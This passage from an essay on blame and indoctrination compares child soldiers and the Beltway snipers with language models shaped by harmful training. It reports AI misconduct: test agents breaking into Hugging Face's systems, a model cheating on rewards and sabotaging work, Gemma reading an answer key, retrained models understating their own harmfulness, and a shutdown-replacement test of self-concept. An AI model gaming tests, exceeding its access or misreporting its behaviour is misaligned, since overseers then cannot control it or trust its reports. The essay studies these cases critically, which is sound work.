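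Muhammad argued on appeal that the state had contradicted itself, because prosecutors said at his trial that he controlled Malvo but at Malvo's trial treated Malvo as acting freely. In *John Allen Muhammad v. Commonwealth of Virginia* (2005), Justice Lemons rejected this argument for the state's highest court. He found ample evidence that Muhammad had directed the whole enterprise, including testimony that Malvo was extremely obedient. But he pointed out that businesses, sports teams and armies also train and direct people without making them insane.

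The comparison to a coach understates what Muhammad did, since he took the place of Malvo's father and gave him a new religion. But the reasoning is sound, because Malvo could have been very obedient and still have understood that he was murdering people. The prosecutors would have contradicted themselves only if they had told one jury that he understood this and the other that he did not.

Malvo first told the police that he had fired the shots himself. He later testified that Muhammad had told him to take responsibility, and that he had pulled the trigger in only two of the shootings. His first confession suggests that an indoctrinated person's own view of who is to blame may be unreliable, because he may have learned to protect the indoctrinator.

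While Malvo awaited trial, his lawyers put him back in touch with his father and a former teacher, and he slowly broke with Muhammad. In 2006 he testified against Muhammad in Maryland without a deal, then pleaded guilty to six murders there. The prosecutor called Muhammad "truly evil" and said that Malvo had "grown tremendously", but still asked for the maximum sentence. The judge told Malvo that he "could have been somebody different" but had taken part knowingly and willingly, and sentenced him to six consecutive terms of life without parole.

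Later litigation concerned Malvo's age. A federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that his Virginia sentences could not stand because the U.S. Supreme Court had limited life without parole for juveniles. According to CNN's *Lee Boyd Malvo Fast Facts* (2026), the Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dropped it in 2020, two days after Virginia's governor signed a law making juvenile offenders with life sentences eligible for parole after 20 years. The parole board denied Malvo parole in August 2022.

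That same month, Maryland's highest court ordered a new sentencing hearing by four votes to three. It was unclear whether the original judge had thought Malvo capable of reform, which would have made the sentence unconstitutional. The hearing has been postponed because Virginia refuses to send Malvo to Maryland and he refuses to appear by video. *‘Beltway sniper’ bid to be resentenced sooner in MD rejected* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an appeals court held that he could not appeal against the postponement. In August Maryland's highest court declined to hear his case, according to Brown (2026), in *Maryland Supreme Court refuses to hear appeal of D.C. sniper*. Malvo is now 41 and may never have the hearing.

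### Is there a fixed amount of blame?

Muhammad's complaint about the two trials is persuasive only if there is a fixed amount of blame for each murder, so that blaming him more means blaming Malvo less. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman calls this assumption the "pie fallacy".

Lemons relied on an earlier Virginia case in which, according to the prosecution, one man held a woman down while another dropped a heavy rock on her head. Each man can be fully to blame for killing her. The man with the rock would be no less guilty if three more men had helped to hold her, since otherwise a murderer could reduce his guilt by recruiting accomplices.

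How much someone is to blame depends on facts about him, such as what he did, what he understood and what else he could have done. An indoctrinator can change those facts, for example by keeping a captive terrified or preventing him from hearing other opinions. This may reduce the captive's blame, but not because the indoctrinator has taken a share of it. Suppose doctors discovered that Kony had been insane since before 1987 and was exempt from blame. Ongwen's childhood would have been the same, so the discovery would be no reason to blame Ongwen more.

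Compensation really is a fixed sum. If two companies together cause 100,000 euros of damage, the victim should receive 100,000 euros once, so whatever one company pays, the other doesn't have to. People may be applying the same reasoning to guilt.

The idea of a fixed sum of blame also suggests that if the one who acted is innocent, somebody else must be guilty. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) describes the worry that machines will create "responsibility gaps", in which they cause harm and nobody can properly be blamed. It mentions that philosophers have compared autonomous weapons with child soldiers. Robert Sparrow, who made the comparison in 2007, argued that both act too independently for a commander to be fairly held responsible for everything they do, but that neither is a proper target of blame. Lubanga's conviction suggests a partial reply, that a commander can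 be to blame for sending a child into battle even if he isn't to blame for each thing the child does there.

### How people assign blame in experiments

An indoctrinator's aims affect how ordinary people judge the person he influenced. In studies published in 2015, the psychologists Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw told participants about someone who did wrong in a situation that a third party had created. Participants blamed the wrongdoer less if the third party had intended the wrong to happen. They did so only when the act exactly matched the intention, seemingly because they then saw the third party as controlling the wrongdoer.

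Phillips and Shaw also tested whether participants were moving blame from one person to the other. They found that neither this nor a belief that the wrongdoer was under greater constraint explained the effect.

The findings may explain why Delgado's theory of transferred intent appeals to people, but they don't show that it is right. A wrongdoer under the same pressure has the same chance to resist, whether or not anyone else wanted the crime. Perhaps people treat another person's intention as a sign of control because it often is one. Someone who wants a captive to commit a crime will usually keep up the pressure until the captive does.

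Less evidence exists on how people divide blame between machines and the humans responsible for them. Stuart and Kneer asked 513 people to judge a farm manager called Jarvis who used a fertilizer that pollutes groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot able to make its own decisions, and participants thought the act about equally wrong in all three cases. Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution affected their judgments much more. But each participant judged only one version and was not asked about the robot's maker, so the study can't show whether blaming a robot protects the company that built it.

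In a 2020 study, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to assign blame in hypothetical fatal crashes involving cars that a person and a computer controlled together. Participants put more blame on whichever one had made a mistake, but when both had, they blamed the machine less than the person. In 2024, Minjoo Joo found that people blamed an AI system more if they saw it as having a mind, and warned that companies could use such systems as scapegoats. A company could therefore affect how the public sees an accident by describing its product as a willful agent, though this would not change what the company had done.

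### Losing the right to blame

Someone who helped make a person a wrongdoer may be the wrong person to condemn him, even if he deserves condemnation. In a 2006 essay on condemning terrorists, G. A. Cohen noted that people can answer a critic without defending what they did, by saying either that the critic has done the same kind of thing or that the critic is partly responsible for the act. Both answers challenge the critic's standing, meaning that particular critic's right to blame them. If Kony called Ongwen a murderer, Ongwen could reply that Kony had trained him to be one. The accusation would still be true, and the survivors of the attacks could make it without inviting that reply.

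Antony Duff applies the idea to criminal trials. He argues that a trial calls a defendant to answer to his fellow citizens, who must also be prepared to answer for how they have treated him. A state that has seriously wronged a defendant may have no right to try him until it has faced up to that wrong, even if he is guilty. Victor Tadros argues that a state that maintains unjust poverty can be complicit in the crimes it leads to, and so lose standing to hold poor offenders responsible. This is a more precise version of Judge Bazelon's concern about society's share in crimes like Benjamin Murdock's, and it doesn't depend on showing that Murdock couldn't control himself.

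It does create a practical problem, which Gary Watson calls a predicament. The state still has to protect people from crime, and many of the people at risk are themselves poor. If it lets offenders go because it has lost the right to condemn them, it fails the same poor neighborhoods again.

The argument applies more easily to Thomas Kwoyelo's trial than to Ongwen's. Uganda prosecuted Kwoyelo after failing to protect him as a child. The ICC did not exist when the LRA took Ongwen, so it could not have failed to protect him. That is one advantage of an outside court, though it doesn't affect how guilty either man was.

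Some philosophers doubt that standing is so important. Macalester Bell argues that even a hypocrite's criticism can be accurate and worth hearing. But she and Cohen could agree that a critic's own faults don't make the accused innocent.

A developer whose training made a model harmful has weak standing to condemn it. If the developer called the model treacherous without acknowledging its own role, people could fairly reply that the developer had trained it. If a model can be blamed at all, that reply would not show that this one was innocent, and the people it harmed could still blame it. The developer could still retrain or withdraw the model, since neither requires standing to blame it.

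The developer can still talk about what its model did, but it is in a better position to do so if it admits its own part. Similarly, a father who left a loaded gun in a drawer can't scold his son for a shooting as though he himself had no part in it, but he can say that they both did wrong.

### Who answered for the break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit AI evaluator, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to find out how the test was scored. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had also breached three organizations during misconfigured tests. Jahangir notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) that recent incidents involving AI agents have intensified the debate over responsibility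 for harm, including harm during testing.

The companies had to explain what happened, and much of their response was voluntary. OpenAI contained the agents, published a technical report and paused some training for two weeks. In August, Anthropic announced that it had stopped its outside hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training. In September, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the break-in. Reuters reported the same month that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry, though Axios said that inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role. As far as public reports show, no court or regulator had penalized either company by early October.

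Criminal law is poorly suited to such cases. In *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, Micallef Grimaud (2026) writes that under Maltese law, the need to prove criminal intent is an obstacle when an AI system causes the criminal act. He distinguishes people who deliberately use AI to do harm from those who act in good faith. A hacker who orders an agent to break into a company is much like McAlevy using his unwitting buyer. But innocent agency requires somebody with a guilty mind, so it doesn't cover a developer that fails to isolate a test properly.

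### What changes in Europe in December 2026

Product liability can make a company pay without proof that anyone was at fault. A revised European Union directive extends it to AI products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that an injured person will have to show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, without having to prove carelessness. Software will count as a product even when a company supplies it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system will count as a manufacturer. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence, and may presume that a product was defective if a company doesn't comply.

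Under the changes, courts assessing whether a product is defective will consider its ability to keep learning after release, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and puts it back on the market will count as its manufacturer. If a court treats fine-tuning as such a modification, a firm that makes a well-behaved model harmful this way could be liable for the result. If a defect comes from an update within the manufacturer's control, the manufacturer can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared only after release.

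The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because only natural persons, not companies, can claim under it, and it does not apply retrospectively. A model that its developer is still testing may not be on the market. Implementation has also been slow. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, only Hungary had adopted the necessary national law by June, and the drafts in other countries differed in ways that could matter in court.

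An AI Liability Directive might have filled some of the gaps, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament are split over bringing such rules back. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in October that strict product liability should also cover software and AI, but the government will not decide until after the Commission's final report, due in late 2027.

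### A developer and Joseph Kony

A developer can have to pay damages for a defective product without being culpable in the way Kony is alleged to be. His alleged crimes require intent and knowledge. Prosecutors allege that he wanted children to fight for him and meant his forces to attack civilians. A developer whose model learned to cheat by accident had no such aim, and can be blamed only for carelessness or for knowingly taking a risk.

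Article 28 of the Rome Statute offers a closer comparison. A military commander can be guilty of crimes by forces under his effective control, even if he did not want them, if he should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them. A developer that ignored published evidence about the effects of narrow training would be more like that commander than like Kony. The comparison is imperfect because Article 28 applies only if the commander's subordinates committed crimes, and it is doubtful that a model can commit one.

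A developer's intent greatly affects how much the developer is to blame for the harm, but it should not affect whatever excuse the model has. A saboteur's poisoned data and a careless scoring rule could produce models with the same understanding of what they are doing and the same inability to change. The saboteur would be guilty of the harm he used his model to cause. A developer that had taken every reasonable precaution might not be to blame, but could still owe compensation.

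## Which features of the human cases apply to trained models

A developer may owe compensation for a model's harmful conduct regardless of what kind of thing the model is. The model itself can have an excuse only if it is the kind of thing people can properly blame.

### Can a model show ill will?

Travis, an imaginary taxi driver, cares only about profit. He comes across a man lying in the road. He can't drive around him, stopping would delay him and nobody is watching, so Travis runs the man over. Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose main goal is profit, does the same thing for the same reason. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, argue that if Travis's indifference makes him blameworthy, Tesber's indifference makes it blameworthy too.

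Altehenger and colleagues mean blame in Watson's attributability sense, which involves disapproving of what an agent did and judging the agent ruthless. An agent is open to such blame if it acts from a desire for something wrong or from a lack of any desire for what is right. On one theory, to desire something is to have a learning system that treats it as a reward, and many AI systems have such a learning system. An AI system such as Tesber could therefore be blameworthy without feeling anything, though Altehenger and colleagues don't claim that it would deserve punishment. In *The point of blaming AI systems*, Altehenger and Menges consider whether it makes sense to extend blame to machines. Blaming a machine could at least be a way to protest against what happened and show commitment to the norm that the machine broke.

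The model trained on insecure code is a weaker candidate than Tesber. It became harmful by imitating examples, and its harmful answers had no common aim. It may lack any desire for what is right, but that lack can explain the conduct only of something that acts on other desires. Anthropic's cheating model fits the account better, because it learned from rewards and sabotaged real work.

Some of Strawson's followers require much more, including an inner life with the right emotional capacities, before anyone could properly blame a machine. They argue that if resentment is a demand for regard, its target must be able to feel such attitudes and recognize the demand. They therefore exempt a program that only imitates people, just as they exempt a psychopath who has learned to pass as considerate.

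Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that blame doesn't require feelings. On Semler's account, a moral agent must be able to act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand them. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, and according to Semler, neither does intending to raise an arm. If beliefs, desires and intentions can all exist without feeling, so can action. The argument is convincing for action but harder to accept for concepts such as pain, since something that had never felt pain might use the word correctly without grasping why pain matters. Semler also doesn't claim that existing AI systems have moral concepts. Having them plausibly requires at least the ability to tell moral rules from mere conventions.

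The insecure-code model may therefore be exempt from blame, and the grounds for leniency matter only if it is not.

### Seven grounds for leniency

The table assumes for the sake of argument that people can properly blame the insecure-code model.

| Ground | Human case | Does it hold for the model? |
|---|---|---|
| A present threat | Hearst's plea of duress | No |
| Illness | Ongwen's and Malvo's pleas | Mostly not |
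| Immaturity | Simmons | In part |
| Inability to see moral reasons | JoJo | Uncertain |
| No way to leave or meet other views | Hearst in the closet, abducted children | It could not leave, but it had met other views |
| No say over the rules | Yaffe's argument about Simmons | Yes, but it counts for little |
| Having been wronged by the shaping | Ongwen's reduced sentence | Only if the model has interests |

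Duress is the feature that most clearly doesn't apply, because nobody was threatening the model when it recommended antifreeze. Even if its training was a kind of coercion, the training had ended by then, just as the LRA's early threats to Ongwen had ended by 2002.

Other models have behaved worse under pressure. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly rejected answers from Gemma 3, an open model. In their preliminary results, this made the model express more frustration and raised the rate at which it read an answer key by 38 percentage points. They call such states "functional welfare", meaning dispositions that resemble contentment or distress and vary with how well a model represents itself as doing, whether or not it feels anything. Such treatment is closer to provocation than to duress. But provocation excuses people because strong feelings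 weaken self-control, and nobody knows whether Gemma has feelings.

Some evidence suggests that harmful training damages a model as well as changing its character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) links the effect to a breakdown in the model's ability to keep different characters distinct and stable. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that such training usually fragmented models' descriptions of themselves, and that deliberately confusing a model about its identity made the misalignment worse. These findings resemble the dissociative disorder that psychiatrists diagnosed in Ongwen and Malvo. But the insanity defense generally requires a loss of understanding or control, and a model can describe itself inconsistently while still understanding that antifreeze is poisonous. The model also gave acceptable answers most of the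 time.

Immaturity applies to trained models better than one might expect. A model doesn't grow up, but Jhaveri and colleagues cite research in which models drifted from their usual character during long conversations, and the further they drifted, the more readily they complied with harmful requests. This is somewhat like a teenager's susceptibility to bad company. Morse's suggestion that people need time to test their ways of reasoning applies even better. The insecure-code model had no time between acquiring its new tendencies and acting on them, whereas Simmons had had years to think about his values.

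The model also could not leave its training, refuse the examples or look for better ones. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) points out that a model that gives harmful advice in one session neither remembers it in the next nor is committed to correcting it. A user might talk it out of praising Hitler, and an hour later it might praise him again to someone else. Unlike a child in the LRA, the model had already processed a vast range of opinions during pretraining, but it had no lasting way to use them against its new tendencies.

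Yaffe argues for leniency toward minors because they can't vote. Models can't vote either, so the argument would seem to cover them. But the main objection to applying it to Simmons also applies to models, since the reasons not to poison someone's husband don't depend on having a vote.

Training can wrong a model only if the model has interests. Such a wrong might call for compassion, as Ongwen's suffering did, but it would not show that the model was less to blame. To argue that it was, the model's defender would have to show that training left it without understanding or a fair chance to act differently.

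### A model that can already state the rules

JoJo acquired his cruel values first and had little chance to learn any others. GPT-4o could explain why poisoning people is wrong before it was trained to imitate insecure code, so the excuse of never having been taught otherwise doesn't apply to the insecure-code model.

Harmful training does not always remove a model's knowledge that its conduct is harmful. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that versions of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned also rated themselves as more harmful and stated more harmful intentions. Not all models assess themselves accurately, since the open model that Weckauff and colleagues trained on insecure code described itself as aligned. Still, a model that rates its own conduct as harmful can at least classify it correctly, whereas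 JoJo, the dictator's son in Susan Wolf's thought experiment, would rate his as good government.

Classifying an act as wrong is different from seeing a reason not to do it. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that irrelevant details changed models' moral judgments, and that negative ones in particular led them to choose less moral actions. This suggests that models may not reliably identify the morally relevant features of a situation. But psychologists have found that trivial circumstances sway people too, and we still hold people responsible for what they do.

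A model's good answers are weak evidence that it recognized and ignored a reason against giving a harmful one. If a man usually walks away from quarrels, a court will reasonably conclude that he could have walked away from the one it is judging. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get kind advice once and advice to poison someone the next time. The kind answer shows that the model can give such advice, but not that it saw a reason against poisoning on the other occasion.

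Better evidence would come from changing the facts about the victims and seeing whether the model's behavior changes. Researchers could test whether it gives harmful advice less often when the likely victims are more numerous or more vulnerable, and whether it abandons a plan when it learns of a new victim. If its behavior changes in these ways, the model recognizes that the harm is wrong, and Levy's argument would support mitigating its blame. If nothing about the victims makes a difference, the case for exempting the model from blame is stronger than the case for exempting JoJo, however well it writes about ethics.

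### Copies and the missing comparison group

Ongwen's judges held it against him that other children had gone through the same captivity and chosen differently. That argument does not work for identical copies of a model. If researchers put the same question to a thousand copies of the insecure-code model, some would give harmful answers and others would not, but the difference would come from the random sampling of words rather than from some copies having resisted their training.

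The closest equivalent to a group of people with the same upbringing is a group of different models with the same training. Most of the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code did not become misaligned in both training runs, so the training does not inevitably make a model misaligned. But unlike the officers who chose to leave the LRA, those models did not decide to resist. They differed in size and design, which no model chooses.

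Copies of a model help test one of Robinson's conditions, that the indoctrination caused the offense. Researchers can compare the altered model with the unaltered original, so they can know more about what caused its conduct than Hearst's jury could know about hers. They may still have less evidence about whether the model could have resisted than the jury had about Hearst.

It is also unclear who the defendant would be. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) lists the philosopher David Chalmers's candidates, including the model itself, a running instance of it, and a thread, which is roughly a single conversation. Chalmers rejects the model partly because it does not change during a conversation and behaves very differently across contexts. *How to Count AIs* (2026) instead proposes looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, so seventeen instances working together might be one agent or several.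 *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) treats each running instance as a separate subject but allows that instances sharing information might form a larger whole.

On the historical view, it matters a great deal whether we are judging the model or a single conversation. The model went through the harmful training, but it also gave all the good answers. A single conversation began after the training ended, so nobody indoctrinated it. It started with its values already in place, like the adult whom Mele's devil creates. It has no better past, but it has had only a few minutes to reconsider anything.

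Punishment raises the same difficulty. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) objects that punishing a whole model would also punish "innocent" instances, while punishing one instance would do little to stop a new one from committing the same crime. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes a way to test what a model treats as itself. Researchers tell a model that someone plans to shut it down and give its work to a replacement, then check whether it accepts an identical copy more readily than an unrelated model. A preference for the copy would be evidence about how the model describes itself, but it would not settle which of them should be held responsible for a crime.

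### Rehabilitation, deprogramming or a second indoctrination

The brief retraining that removed most of GPT-4o's harmful answers resembles rehabilitation in its result, but its method looks much worse. Staff who help a former child soldier return home can teach and encourage him, but he can reject what they say. Even deprogrammers argued with the converts they had locked up. Retraining doesn't give the model anything it can consider and reject. It adjusts the parameters until good answers become more likely, just as the earlier training made bad ones more likely.

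It still matters whether a change restores an earlier self. If the psychologists who altered Sally reversed their work, her friends would be glad, and the old Sally would surely have wanted it. Retraining GPT-4o to behave as it used to could similarly count as rehabilitation, to the extent that the original assistant was a prior self. Retraining a model that acquired its harmful tendency during pretraining may be sensible, but it would not restore a prior self.

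A user could try to reason a model out of a harmful goal, as an exit counselor does with a cult member, but the effect would end with the conversation. Retraining has a lasting effect, but it does not depend on persuading the model.

A model's own account is also a poor test of whether retraining has worked, because it can make the model seem safer than it is. In the experiments with GPT-4.1, the smaller versions described themselves as less harmful and expressed less harmful intentions after retraining, but their answers were still more harmful than these reports suggested.

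Some people may want retraining to be a punishment. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) argues that conditions are right for the public to want to punish AI, and describes negative feedback used to improve a model as a form of punishment. This uses the word too broadly, since a thermostat also responds to feedback and adjusting it does not punish it. If retraining did hurt the model, developers would need a reason for hurting it beyond the need to make it safe.

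That possibility is a central concern of the literature on AI welfare. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain whose mind matches an ordinary adult's. The company that makes her wants her to be safe, so when she begins to believe that humans should not dominate AI systems, it deletes the belief. It also deceives her about whether she has left the laboratory, to see how she would behave outside. If the company did this to a human, people would call it brainwashing, and Bradley and Saad think it wrongs Emma too.

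Emma can't consent in advance to the process that shapes her into someone who consents, and she can't give informed consent while the company is deceiving her. If the company argues that an unsafe Emma would be worse for everyone, Bradley and Saad answer that people have often justified atrocities against outsiders this way. They don't want developers to release dangerous systems either. They conclude that developers should delay creating systems like Emma until they can align them ethically. They also conclude that even a 1% chance that she has interests comparable to a human's means the company must justify her treatment.

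The argument extends to advanced successors of current AI systems, such as one that keeps learning and can revise itself through reflection. GPT-4o, as used in the insecure-code experiment, was much less advanced. A warning against creating a dangerous model also comes too late if the model already exists. The alternatives are to withdraw, confine or retrain it, and if it has interests, withdrawing or confining it may also wrong it. Retraining could then be the least bad option, though still a harmful one.

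In *Against the "Value Alignment" of Future Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from Ethical Systems, Eric Schwitzgebel imagines parents who could press a button to make a baby grow up with exactly their own values. He thinks this would be a gross violation of the child's autonomy, and that people should leave superintelligent AI similar freedom to develop its own values. In *Against Safety and Alignment* (2025), he adds that conscious AI with human-like capacities must be able to choose against human interests. The button example is a good objection to permanently fixing all of an AI's values, but it is less persuasive against removing a tendency to recommend poison, since parents who find their child torturing animals are right to do a great deal to stop it.

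Researchers disagree about how much AI safety and AI welfare conflict. MINT's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent work, credits the philosophers Long, Sebo and Sims with identifying a structural tension between the two. *AI Welfare Risks* argues that reinforcement learning and restrictions on behavior could harm near-future systems, but calls the tension with safety only partial. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts whether safety work and welfare work would support or obstruct each other, and found little agreement. Some said that a well-aligned system would need less coercive control. The survey probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously.

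Jhaveri and colleagues think retraining can serve both aims. When they fine-tuned Gemma on its own narrated solutions, it expressed less frustration and broke fewer rules. They want developers to train directly for functional welfare. But a company also has an incentive to remove the appearance of suffering, as Bradley and Saad warn in Emma's case. A captor who trains his captive to be cheerful has not shown that captivity is good for the captive. If training suppresses a model's signs of distress, researchers lose evidence they may need later.

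### The case against using these precedents

These legal rules were all made for human beings. Duress excuses people because almost anyone would give in to the fear of death. The juvenile cases assume that a boy will change as he grows up. Compassion for Harris depends on the pain he felt as a child. A critic can fairly say that a language model has none of these features, and that calling its training an upbringing evokes sympathy but adds no information.

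*Irresponsible Counselors* warns that attributing a "moral history" to a model treats a statistical predictor of text as a person. The history behind the model's behavior consists of design decisions, training data and safety work, and it belongs to institutions. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, Wasserziehr worries that the more people humanize these systems, the easier it becomes for their makers to dodge responsibility. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* likewise suggests shifting moral responsibility from models to the people who design, deploy and use them.

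The critics are right that excuses based on fear or pain don't apply to models, unless evidence appears that models feel them. But the arguments about JoJo and Sally depend on what someone can understand and whether they had a fair chance to change, not on suffering. Those questions make sense for any agent that acts for reasons, including one without a childhood. If a model is not such an agent, it is exempt from blame anyway, so the comparison does not wrongly excuse it.

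Wasserziehr's worry is harder to dismiss. Blaming a model need not reduce the blame its developer deserves, but a company under investigation has a strong incentive to talk about its model's character instead of its own decisions. Read carefully, the human cases give the company little support. People don't think better of Kony because Ongwen was guilty, and a company that says its model was indoctrinated has to explain who indoctrinated it.
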